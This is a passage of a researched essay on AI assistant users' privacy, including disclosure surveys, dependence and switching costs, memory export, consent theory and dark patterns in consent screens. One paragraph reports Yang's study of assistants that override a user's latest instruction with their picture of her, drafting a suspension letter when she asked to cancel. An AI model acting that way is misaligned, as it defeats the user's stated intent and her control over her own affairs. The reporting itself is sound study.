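*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and found the familiar gap between privacy concern and disclosure. Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their own conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their personal finances, and 27% had used it for mental health support. At least 29% of the sample must have discussed health or wellness while considering chatbot conversations sensitive, since only 18% did not rate them that way (47 − 18 = 29).

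The researchers report that people refused to trade personal data for better service, but their results are more specific than that. Respondents rated their willingness from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral:

| Data they would let a chatbot use | In return for more personal answers | In return for a subscription worth $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
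| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |

People were fairly willing to let a chatbot use what they had already told it, but not to give it access to other parts of their lives. They were roughly neutral about having their chat history used to improve search results (47.7), and clearly unwilling to have it used to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). These answers are consistent with their disclosures, because someone can tell an assistant about her health, accept that it will use this to help her, and still object if the information is used elsewhere.

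In another part of the survey, each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations were shared with someone else. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including the recipient, the purpose, whether the user had been told or asked, and whether the conversations were anonymous. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect on the ratings. People rated sharing with a hospital about the same as sharing with an insurer, and sharing for AI safety research about the same as sharing for advertising. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details did affect the ratings, and the researchers conclude that people care most about such safeguards.

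The effects were small, however. With all three safeguards in place, a typical scenario scored about 41 out of 100 for appropriateness, still below neutral. Leaving people uninformed lowered the score by about four points, keeping identifying details by two, and not anonymizing the conversations by a little over one. Without any of the safeguards, the score would be about 34. Respondents objected to secrecy, but asking people for consent in advance scored no better than merely telling them that someone had collected their data. Respondents might have valued being asked if the scenarios had made clear that they could say no.

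Users do seem to care who gets their data and why. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, people were much more comfortable with an AI company using inferences to improve conversations than with advertisers using them. However, the study built its scenarios by combining details at random, which produced some strange cases, such as a charitable foundation personalizing advertising. People who had to judge 30 of these scenarios may have paid attention only to the simplest cues.

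A British survey separated the possible uses more clearly. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, questioned 211 people in the United Kingdom who used an AI assistant at least monthly. They did not mention privacy when recruiting, so as not to attract people who were especially interested in it. They then described ten possible practices and harms, and asked whether participants had considered each one before and how much it concerned them. Six of the ten are shown here:

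| Practice or harm | Had considered it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Company trains its models on chats | 76% | 9% |
| Company staff read chats | 40% | 25% |
| Authorities use chats in a criminal investigation | 46% | 29% |
| Advertisers buy health insights drawn from chats | 39% | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy financial predictions drawn from chats | 20% | 59% |
| Hackers leak chats with names and email addresses | 52% | 63% |

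Participants had very little concern about training on their data, even though most had thought of it. This helps explain why only 15 of the 211 (7%) had opted out. Their low concern also fits Zou's finding that American users would pay much less to avoid training than to avoid human review.

But many participants misunderstood training. When shown a mock-up of an opt-out setting, 36% thought that switching training off would also remove what the model had already learned from their data, and another 10% thought it would have no effect. About 43% expected that deleting their chat history would remove what the model had learned from it within days. Malki and colleagues suspect that participants saw training as a vague kind of product improvement and did not realize that a model can memorize text. People have less reason to worry about disclosing data if they believe they can later remove it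 from the model.

The participants did hold some things back. When asked to assume the information was relevant to their task, 93% were not at all willing to share banking details, compared with 21% for health and medical history. More than a quarter had removed sensitive information from their messages. Some found this hard to keep up because they got vague answers when their questions were vague. One said, "I feel the responses I get back are too generic".

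Other participants saw little point in protecting themselves. One assumed that there were no protections "other than safety in numbers", and another said that even people who avoid the app are "still hoovered up as a data point". Malki and colleagues found such cynicism or distrust in the comments of 14 of the 151 people (about 9%) who gave usable answers to open questions. Others may have felt the same way without saying so. Some of these distrustful participants became more careful about what they shared, while others gave up. One participant described a problem closer to ignorance, saying "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

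An American survey, *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), found similar distrust among people who kept using chatbots. It collected answers from 267 users, mostly young and well educated, through social media and personal contacts. On five-point scales, they averaged 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handled personal data securely and responsibly, 2.18 for comfort with sharing personal information, and 2.30 for feeling informed about privacy practices. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, but Malki and colleagues' much lower figure for opting out of training suggests that many people don't act on such intentions.

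People who know more about computers do not necessarily disclose less. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied 41 people, mostly students and staff in computer science circles. Each discussed an everyday topic, such as a pet or a morning routine, with a simple chatbot and filled in a written form about a different topic. The researchers scored each of the ten answers from 0 (nothing sensitive revealed) to 2 (more revealed than the question asked). Total scores averaged 15 for the chatbot conversations and 12 for the forms. Afterward, only six participants named a concrete consequence of a privacy breach, such as blackmail or unwanted advertising, and 12 said they did nothing to protect their privacy when using chatbots.

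Ive and colleagues see signs of the privacy paradox because some participants with privacy expertise still shared freely. However, the researchers had promised everyone that the data would be anonymous and would stay on local computers, and nobody had to answer a question they disliked. An expert who believed that promise had good reason to share. The more useful finding is that people revealed more in conversation than on a form, which suggests that a chat can draw out details they would not otherwise have written down.

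### What chat records add

Surveys depend on people's reports about themselves, so researchers have also studied what users typed. *Trust No Bot*, a 2024 paper by Mireshghallah and colleagues, was an early analysis of public collections of chatbot conversations. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, such work found that people often discussed sensitive subjects and revealed email addresses, health conditions and even passport numbers. One of the collections, ShareGPT, contained so much identifying information, including social security numbers, that its publishers withdrew it. People therefore commonly shared intimate information with assistants before most assistants could remember earlier conversations.

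A chat log contains what a user disclosed, but not what she left out, what she believed would happen to her data, or whether she had looked at the settings. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) therefore combined an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations with interviews of 19 users, who described constant trade-offs between privacy, usefulness and convenience. According to Malki and colleagues, many of them also misunderstood how ChatGPT produces its answers, for example by assuming that it works like a search engine, and so found it hard to foresee that a model might memorize their words. Such misunderstandings can lead people to undervalue protection (*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, 2026).

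Some people may disclose more because an assistant does not seem like a place where others could see them. *Me, Myself and AI*, an August 2026 conference paper, reports preliminary findings from interviews with regular users, many of whom think of AI as a "tool" and not as a platform like a social network. They see only the assistant in a chat window, so they may not picture an audience as they would when posting on a social network. That impression can be badly wrong. In August 2025, researchers discovered that people could find ChatGPT conversations, some containing medical records, through Google because users had shared them without realizing what this would do.

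### Which explanations fit assistant users

It is easier to explain why people who worry about privacy still disclose information than why they don't protect themselves. People usually have to disclose something to get a useful answer, so they can care a great deal about privacy and still disclose. Solove's argument helps explain why they disclose, as does the view that people keep their expectations about information after they have shared it. Neither explains why so few people use protective settings, even though ChatGPT users, at least, can often use them and still get the answer.

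Lack of knowledge is the best-supported explanation for why people who worry about privacy still disclose. Most of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on their chats, and 71% of Malki and colleagues' participants did not know that they could opt out. Indifference is also part of the explanation, but mainly for training. The British users who were indifferent to training were often worried about leaks, advertising and financial profiling, so their inaction is not evidence that they would accept those too.

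Resignation and cynicism clearly exist among assistant users, but nobody has yet used questions designed for the purpose to measure how common they are. There is even less evidence on present bias. People have good reason to want quick answers about their health, so asking immediately does not show that they gave too little weight to the future. A better test would be to ask people whether they later regret what they disclosed, and whether they would have wanted something to stop them.

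Some people may also disclose because they would struggle without the assistant. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* suggests that going without ChatGPT may be harder for older adults, people writing in a second language and those looking for therapy, though its interviews did not test this. If this is true, some of the people with the most sensitive information to disclose may also have the fewest alternatives, and a survey of average users would miss them.

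### What a disclosure can prove

Two people might send an assistant the same message about numb fingers and leave on the setting that allows training on their conversations. One has read the explanation of the setting and likes the thought of helping later patients. The other has never opened the settings page. The company's records would be identical, although only the first person has authorized training. Evidence that both worry about privacy would not show whether either had consented, because people can knowingly and validly consent to something that worries them, as most surgical patients do.

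Malki and colleagues' data show how little a company can learn about consent from its records of who opted out. Of their 211 participants, 15 had opted out of training, and only 61 knew that they could. If all 15 were among those 61, then 46 people knew about the option and left training on, while 150 did not know they had a choice. A company that treated all 196 people who had not opted out as willing would be relying on a decision that about three quarters of them had never made. The other 46 may have agreed in a fuller sense, but that depends on whether they understood what training does and what they thought they would lose by refusing.

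## How dependence on an assistant affects the freedom to refuse

Suppose the woman with the numb fingers has used the same assistant for a year. She dictates reports to it when typing hurts, and it keeps a record of her symptoms, her medicine and her worries about work. The company then announces that it will use conversations for a new purpose. She dislikes the idea but keeps using the assistant as before.

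Her dependence could have weakened her agreement in any of three ways. She may lose more by refusing than she would have a year ago. She may have grown attached to the assistant, so she trusts it more and tells it more. Or she may open it so automatically each morning that she never makes a decision.

### When refusing means leaving

Dependence puts the most pressure on a user's choice when refusing means moving to a rival, because she then has to consider what she would lose or spend by moving (the switching cost). The table gives invented monthly values for her current assistant and for a rival with better privacy terms.

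| | Stay | Move, if switching costs $10 | Move, if switching costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the assistant to her | $30 | $28 | $28 |
| Privacy cost | −$8 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Switching cost | $0 | −$10 | −$1 |
| What she is left with | $22 | $16 | $25 |

A user would be $4 better off with a rival assistant if switching were free. She leaves if switching costs $1 and stays if it costs $10, although she values privacy and good answers just as much in both cases. Her staying therefore doesn't show that she is content with the privacy terms, since any switching cost above $4 would keep her from moving to the rival she prefers.

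A higher switching cost also lets the company impose worse terms without losing her. If switching costs $10, the company could raise her privacy cost from $8 to almost $14 before she left. If switching costs $1, it would have to cut her privacy cost to below $5 to keep her.

In practice, most of the loss from switching comes at once, while the loss of privacy continues for as long as she uses the service. The $10 could stand for $120 of lost time and convenience spread over a year. If she expects to use an assistant for three more years, the same $120 comes to $3.33 a month, which is less than the $4 she would gain, so she should switch. Present bias may still keep her from switching, since she would feel the whole loss this week.

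The loss can also grow as she uses the assistant. Suppose each month of use adds $5 to the one-off cost of leaving, and leaving would gain her $48 over the following year. Leaving is worthwhile until the tenth month, when the cost reaches $50. Her choice of the assistant in the first month is therefore better evidence of what she wants than her staying in the tenth. Companies often change their terms after people have settled in, as OpenAI did when it introduced advertising.

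### How memory raises the cost of leaving

She would lose, among other things, the assistant's memory of her. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes an imbalance in which one party to a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine their shared history far better than the other. This differs from a seller knowing something the buyer does not, because the woman took part in all of her conversations. But a year later, only the company can readily find what she wrote in March and connect it with what she wrote in May.

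Dorri and Zwick build on the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory of power. According to Emerson, the more a person depends on something another party controls, the more power that party has over them, and finding alternatives reduces that power. Here the company controls access to the shared history. As the woman relies on the assistant to track her symptoms and commitments, she may stop tracking them herself, and leaving would then mean losing something she uses in place of her own memory. Dorri and Zwick expect this dependence to be stronger if she cannot take the history with her, if one assistant covers many parts of her life, or if she comes to believe that she could not manage without it. They add that when the history includes intimate disclosures, leaving is hard psychologically as well as practically.

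These are hypotheses for other researchers to test. *The Memory Wars* (2025) goes further and calls AI memory the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created, stronger than the lock-in of business software, which firms hesitate to replace because moving their data is expensive. That seems exaggerated for many users. The woman still knows her own age and medicine and could type them into another assistant in a few minutes. She might also miss the memory less than she expects, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred answers without their personal memories about as often as answers with them. But she would have to leave to find that out, and the fear of losing the memory could be enough to keep her.

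### What export tools change

Companies have begun to make switching assistants easier, partly to win each other's customers. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, October 2026) reported that most major assistants let people download their conversations, that Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and that Claude accepts a summary of another assistant's memory. Google promises in *Make the switch* (2026) that new users will not have to start "from scratch". To move to Claude, a user pastes a prepared request into her old assistant for all the information it has about her, then copies the reply into Claude (Tom's Guide, *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*). If that works, it could bring a switching cost of $10 much closer to $1.

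The transfer may be incomplete, because the old assistant writes the summary. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each keep memories in their own system, with no shared format. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that a new model can lose information when it writes, retrieves or reads memories. The transfer can also carry over mistakes. If the old assistant recorded "User likes Nirvana" when the person had only asked for similar bands, the new assistant has no way to detect the error.

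Moving a memory is also a large disclosure. The woman told the first company about her health over many months, usually to get a particular question answered. She would give the second company all of it in a minute, along with her sister's diagnosis, and the first company would keep its copy until she deleted it. But she can read the summary and remove parts of it before she pastes it. This may be the first time many people see much of their profile in one place and decide which parts another company should have.

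She could also keep the record herself. ChatGPT lets people on the free plan write standing instructions of up to 1,500 characters, which accompany every chat (Vonk, 2026, *Which AI assistant?*). That is roughly 250 words, enough to describe her condition, her job and the kind of answers she likes. She could use the same text with any other assistant, so she would depend less on the company's record of her, though she would have to remember to update it.

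### Heavy use and emotional dependence

A file of facts does not help much with emotional dependence. The most detailed research on how this dependence develops comes from two linked studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, without people reading them. It compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users' conversations contained more emotional cues of every kind measured, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

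The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies, which differed only slightly between the two groups. Power users were a little more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did, and they reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed. Someone who would be upset by such a change has a reason to keep using the assistant even if they can export their data.

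For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial dependence.

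Fang and colleagues did not control how long participants talked to the chatbot, so their study cannot show that heavy use makes people dependent. Some participants may have talked longer because they were becoming attached. The average was just over five minutes a day, though one participant averaged nearly 28. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show how people's loneliness or social lives would have changed over that month anyway. Strong dependence was unusual at the outset, and dependence scores averaged 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week.

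Fang and colleagues assigned the topics at random. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those given personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. One would expect the opposite if confiding in an assistant were enough to cause dependence. However, the topic also affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal times partly undoes the random assignment. The difference also disappeared at longer daily use, and answering a daily prompt about gratitude is quite different from confiding in an assistant unprompted.

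Research on AI companions, which are sold as friends or partners, is more consistent with a link between confiding and dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependence after they disclosed their problems and received support. One said of venting to an AI that "it feels like I have no one else". Confiding may bring comfort that makes people want to confide again. This cycle could be weaker with an assistant, because people who use companions have chosen a product designed for closeness.

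*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI for companionship, and those who had used it as a friend were lonelier. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led to the use, the use had affected people's social lives, or something else explained both. If lonely people turn to assistants, they start out with fewer alternatives, which makes it harder to refuse a company's terms, but if assistants make people lonelier, the companies are helping to remove those alternatives.

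Most people who talk to AI about their lives could probably give it up without great distress. Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults for Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions*. All of them used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broad category that included amusing themselves. If they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. People may misjudge how they would feel, but the answers suggest that emotional distress would make refusing hard for a minority. One person in that minority wrote that poor health kept them isolated and that they relied on AI for social needs.

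### Attachment, trust and disclosure

Attachment can also weaken consent without making refusal harder, because it can change what a person thinks she is doing when she confides. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people who used companions such as Replika. They distinguished horizontal privacy, which concerns what a user lets her conversation partner know, from vertical privacy, which concerns what the company behind that partner can do with the information. A message to an AI companion goes to both the companion and the company, and the two are less plainly separate than a human friend and the company that runs a messaging app.

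The participants felt safe confiding in something that was always available and did not judge them, and several were more willing to seek support from it than from people they knew. Many still held some things back, including one who shared only "medium range" secrets, but they felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with the information they did share. They were aware of the risk despite their attachment, and their difficulty was closer to resignation.

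Some people may form such attachments more readily than others. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and measured their attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance in close relationships. Participants with higher attachment anxiety were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT (standardized coefficient 0.43) and trusted it more (0.27). About 39% of all participants found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and this was more common among those with higher attachment anxiety.

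Anxious participants did not report significantly more worry about relying on ChatGPT too much. This could mean that the people most at risk of dependence do not recognize the risk, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference, since the coefficient was 0.18 in the direction of more worry. The trust result is also less relevant to privacy than it seems, because Wang and colleagues measured trust with a single statement, "I trust ChatGPT to provide accurate information for my needs", which concerns its answers and not the company's handling of data.

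People can be open with an AI assistant without trusting the company to keep their secrets. In Elon University's survey, 73% said they were open and honest when chatting with AI, but only 31% had a lot of or complete trust that their conversations were private and confidential. At least 42% were therefore open without much confidence in their privacy. Many of those who described telling AI things they told nobody else said it did not judge them. Their openness reflects relief at not being judged by people they know, and a company could easily mistake it for confidence in its data practices.

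Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Those with smaller social networks were more willing to disclose personal information to chatbots. The association was weak, and all the variables in the statistical model together explained only about 3% of the variation in disclosure. So a company could not safely judge how isolated people are by how much they tell an assistant.

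### Habit and the missing decision

A person who uses an assistant every day does not usually reconsider its terms each time, but this need not undermine her consent. A blood donor who signed up years ago and gives each spring without much thought is still acting on her own decision. Similarly, someone who knowingly allowed training on her data can leave the setting on for years, and her consent continues as long as the use stays the same and she remembers that she can withdraw.

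Habit is a problem for consent when the user never decided to share her data, or when the company starts doing something new with it. If a company treats continued use as acceptance of new terms, it relies on an act that many people perform without thinking, such as opening an app on the way to work. Someone who depends on the assistant is likely to open it sooner and more often than an occasional user, so she is likely to be among the first people the company counts as having agreed.

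People can also start approving permission requests automatically when the requests are frequent. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of assistants that can open files and run commands, asked people who applied to take part how often they chose "Always Allow" just to stop a prompt from appearing. Someone who does this has decided to stop the interruptions, but she hasn't decided to share the files unless she read what the prompt was for.

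Habitually relying on an assistant's drafts could also affect how people carry out a refusal. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that let their picture of a user override her latest instruction. In an experiment with 360 participants, some received a letter that suspended an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it, and 75% of them sent it. Only 11 of the senders still said that they had wanted to cancel, so most had apparently accepted suspension or did not mind the difference. Those 11 had sent a letter that did not do what they said they had wanted. Someone who has an assistant write her request to delete an account could make the same mistake.

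### What researchers have not yet measured

No published study appears to have measured people's dependence on an assistant and tested whether it leads them to consent to a use of their data more readily, or less freely. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults in detail about their dependence on AI, but its questionnaire did not cover consent. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which suggests that people who use AI more may prefer settings that share more data. However, frequent use is not the same as dependence, and people who like technology may both use AI more and share more data. In the Spanish study by Tran and colleagues, more dependent people also trusted assistants more, but the study did not ask them to agree to any use of their data.

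A better study would first measure dependence, then ask people to allow a real use of their chats. Half could refuse without losing anything, and the other half would lose a feature if they refused. If dependent people agreed more often than others only when they would otherwise lose the feature, the threat of losing it would be the likely cause. If they agreed more often even when they had nothing to lose, attachment or habit would be a better explanation. Companies already hold useful data on this question. When Anthropic asked its existing users in 2025 whether it could train on their chats, it could have compared the answers of people who used Claude for hours a day with those of people who opened it once a month.

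### Threats and the lack of alternatives

Philosophers disagree about how much a person can stand to lose by refusing before their agreement stops being voluntary, and even good data would not settle the question. In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves them no reasonable alternative and is wrong to make. A robber meets both conditions, because he threatens something he has no right to do. A shopkeeper who will not hand over bread without payment meets at most the first, since nobody has a right to free bread from the shop.

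On this view, a company that tells a new user to accept training on her data or go elsewhere is making an offer rather than coercing her, because she is no worse off than before if she declines. A user of several years who declined the same terms would lose something she already has. Whether that makes the proposal a threat depends on what she was entitled to keep. She probably has no right to the service for life, but she has a much stronger claim to her own conversations and to the record the assistant has built from them. A company that let her take these with her would be withdrawing an offer, but withholding them until she accepted new terms would come much closer to a threat.

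In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone has wronged her. She imagines a woman living in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody stops the woman from leaving, but she stays because she would die in the desert, so her choice is not voluntary. A second woman cannot leave her city because an electric fence surrounds it. She stays voluntarily, however, because she loves the city and has never wanted to leave.

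On this account, most locked-in users act voluntarily. In the worked example, the woman who faces a $10 switching cost could still move and be left with $16 of value a month, which is worse than staying but still acceptable. The account is more likely to count agreement as involuntary for the survey respondent who relied on AI for company because of poor health, or for someone who would lose her job without an assistant. Even then, dependence undermines a user's agreement only if it is the reason she agrees. A dependent user who would gladly share her chats to help train a model agrees voluntarily, like the woman who loves her fenced city.

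### Free plans, rivals and models at home

How acceptable the alternatives are depends partly on what a person uses the assistant for. The woman with the numb fingers could have waited for the doctor's office to open, as people did until recently. If she needed help with a report due at noon, a rival assistant would be a more realistic substitute. In Elon University's survey, 31% already used two chatbots regularly and another 16% used three or more, although using several also meant disclosing information to several companies.

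Being able to switch to a rival helps only if the rivals' terms differ, and the five that Christakis compared all train on chats by default. If the rival in the worked example also had a privacy cost of $8, switching would leave the woman with $20 at best, less than the $22 she gets by staying. She would do better to stay with her current assistant and opt out of training, if she can. Dependence therefore matters most for uses of her data that she cannot switch off, such as human review for safety, and for uses that she cannot switch off without losing something she needs.

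Free plans make it cheaper to try a rival. According to Vonk, Claude's memory works on the free plan, though free users cannot search their old chats. But a free plan can have privacy drawbacks, such as the advertising on ChatGPT's. A user who cannot afford to avoid the advertisements and has too much work to manage with fewer messages has fewer acceptable options than a wealthier user who depends on the assistant equally.

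A local model runs on the user's own computer, so no company has to receive the conversation. It can be a good substitute for a hosted assistant when rewording letters or summarizing notes. But the most capable downloadable models need far more computing power than an ordinary laptop has, and the smaller ones are less reliable on hard questions, such as whether a medicine could explain a numb hand. The user also has to install the model and keep it up to date. Local models are therefore a real alternative for people with some technical skill, and for tasks that do not need the best available answer.

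### Unfair terms that people accept voluntarily

An agreement can be voluntary and still be unfair. Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stuck in the snow and charges ten times the usual price. The motorist gladly pays, and both are better off than if the truck had driven past, but the driver has taken unfair advantage of the motorist's situation. Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) allows that exploitation can be consensual and benefit both sides. It proposes measuring a fair price by what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side could profit from the other's special need.

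The worked example shows roughly how this would apply to an assistant. If the woman could switch for free, the company would have to lower her privacy cost to $4 to match the rival (30 − 4 = 26). It imposes $8, and because switching costs her $10, it could impose almost $14. On Wertheimer's measure, anything above $4 is an advantage the company gets from her difficulty in leaving. She may already understand the terms perfectly, so correcting this would take better terms or a lower switching cost, not a clearer explanation.

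Companies currently offer the same terms to everyone, so they are not singling out people who depend on them. But Phang and colleagues have shown that software can detect signs of dependence in conversations, and Wang and colleagues found that anxious users wrote somewhat differently even when most of their messages were about homework or facts. Wang and colleagues warn that a company could one day detect when someone needs reassurance and put up a paywall at that moment. That company would closely resemble the tow-truck driver, because it would set its price by the customer's need.

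### Why patients can depend on doctors and still consent

One might object that if dependence undermined consent, hardly anyone could consent to medical treatment. A patient with a gangrenous leg may have to choose between amputation and death, which is a worse position than any assistant user is in. Yet the surgeon may amputate if the patient understands the operation and agrees to it.

On Wertheimer's account, a patient with gangrene can validly consent to surgery because the surgeon did not cause the gangrene and does not threaten her. But she also has protections that do not depend on her bargaining power. Her doctor has a duty to put her health first and keep her secrets, and can lose the right to practise for failing in either. She can usually ask for a second opinion and have her records sent to another doctor. These protections limit how far a doctor can exploit her dependence, so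 she does not have to rely on consent alone.

Companies that provide AI assistants mostly have no duties comparable to a doctor's, although some scholars propose giving them fiduciary duties. They must keep their promises and obey consumer and data protection law, but they may generally design their products and set their terms in their own interest. A user therefore relies more on her own agreement for protection than a patient does, so dependence does more harm when it makes that agreement less free.

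Doctors have financial interests too, and some break their duties. Those duties can also make people less willing to talk. One person with bipolar disorder told Elon University that they hid the worst of it from a therapist, for fear of being forced into hospital, but described it fully to a chatbot. The chatbot may have been easier to confide in because it had no power to act, though the therapist's power exists partly to protect patients.

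The amputation is for the patient's benefit, whereas training on a user's chats mostly benefits the company and its other customers. Asking to train on those chats is more like a doctor asking a patient to take part in a research study. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, calls for particular caution when a possible participant depends on the doctor who is asking, and says that someone independent of the relationship should then seek the consent. It also says that refusing must never harm the patient's relationship with the doctor.

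Training on chats is usually far less risky than a drug trial, so giving every user an independent adviser would be excessive. The rule about refusal is much easier to apply, since a company only has to leave the rest of the service unchanged when a user refuses. ChatGPT's training switch comes close to meeting this rule, but Gemini's setting does not, because it also controls whether new chats appear in the user's saved activity, which matters most to people who depend on those chats.

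## How interfaces and conversations steer people towards disclosure

Even when people can refuse without losing anything, a company can get most of them to agree, because their answers depend partly on how it asks. The designer of a consent screen decides which option is preselected, how large each button is and how many clicks a refusal takes. An assistant can also draw out information without a consent screen, by being sympathetic or asking one more question. Researchers have run large experiments on consent screens since 2018 but have only recently begun to test how conversations affect disclosure.

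### What experiments with consent screens found

The designer Harry Brignull began cataloguing "dark patterns" in 2010. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines them as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into acting. *Cookiescanner* (2023) describes a common classification with five strategies. Nagging interrupts people with a request, often repeatedly. Obstruction makes one choice harder than another, and sneaking hides information. Interface interference makes some options stand out and others easy to miss. Forced action makes people do something extra to get what they came for. A company can also bundle several permissions under one button, so that people can't give one without the rest.

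Early research mostly counted these designs, usually in the cookie banners that ask visitors for permission to track them. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a manual check of 300 news sites that found dark patterns on 297. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) used software to examine banners on 680 of the UK's most visited websites. Only 11.8% met three basic conditions: visitors consented by a clear act, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. Half of the sites had no button for refusing everything.

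Such counts cannot show whether a design changes anyone's answer, so researchers also ran experiments. In one, Luguri and Strahilevitz offered people a dubious identity-theft protection service. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody had to pay. Mild dark patterns roughly doubled the number who signed up, and aggressive ones roughly quadrupled it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the aggressive versions provoked a backlash, while the mild ones often went unnoticed. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore do better with the mild ones.

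Two other experiments studied website notices that ask for consent to data collection. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie banner on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited.

| Design | What the researchers compared | Result | Study |
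|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Boxes ticked in advance or left empty | About 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users accepted everything when the boxes were ticked; under 0.1% did when they were empty | Utz and colleagues |
| Unequal prominence | "Accept" as a highlighted button or as a plain text link, with no option to decline | 50.8% of phone users clicked the button and 39.2% the link | Utz and colleagues |
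| Obstruction | "Reject all" missing from the first page or shown there | Acceptance was 22 to 23 percentage points higher when it was missing | Nouwens and colleagues |
| Bundling | Only "accept all" and "reject all", or also a list of purposes or companies | Acceptance of everything was 9 to 20 points lower with a list | Nouwens and colleagues |

Pre-ticked boxes have such a large effect because most people submit a form as they find it. Among visitors in Utz and colleagues' study who either accepted or refused every category of cookie, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55% accepted when they started ticked. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 0.2% would have accepted in either case, about 16.5% would have refused in either case, and the remaining 83% would have given whichever answer the website had selected.

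Cookie banners are an extreme case, however. About 85% of visitors normally spent less than ten seconds on that website, so they had little reason to think about its cookies. A person deciding about an assistant she uses every day has more at stake and may look more carefully. Visitors also responded in much the same way whether the banner mentioned "cookies" or "your data", and whether or not it linked to a privacy policy.

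In a study of 40 people by Nouwens and colleagues, one participant refused every request, however many clicks it took. But when the researchers showed participants a record of their choices, 11 disagreed that it matched their ideal preferences. Most of the 40 were young and well educated, and the researchers recruited many of them through a computer science mailing list, so the group should have coped better than average. These results cast doubt on some defenders' argument for the current approach, which Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues describe in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, that consumers who care will protect themselves.

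The evidence on repetition is weaker, because neither experiment isolated its effect. In a small survey that Utz and colleagues ran alongside their experiment, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on the banner said they did so because it annoyed them, and 13 mentioned habit. Of the 94 people who said what they expected from clicking "Decline", 28 thought it would keep them out of the website. People who expect this could feel pressure to accept, even though this website had not threatened to exclude them.

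### Anthropic's request to train on chats

In 2025, Anthropic gave up its opt-in rule for training and had to get an answer from existing Claude users. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, announced that users could choose whether to let the company use their chats and coding sessions to improve its models. New users would choose at sign-up, and existing users would see a pop-up window.

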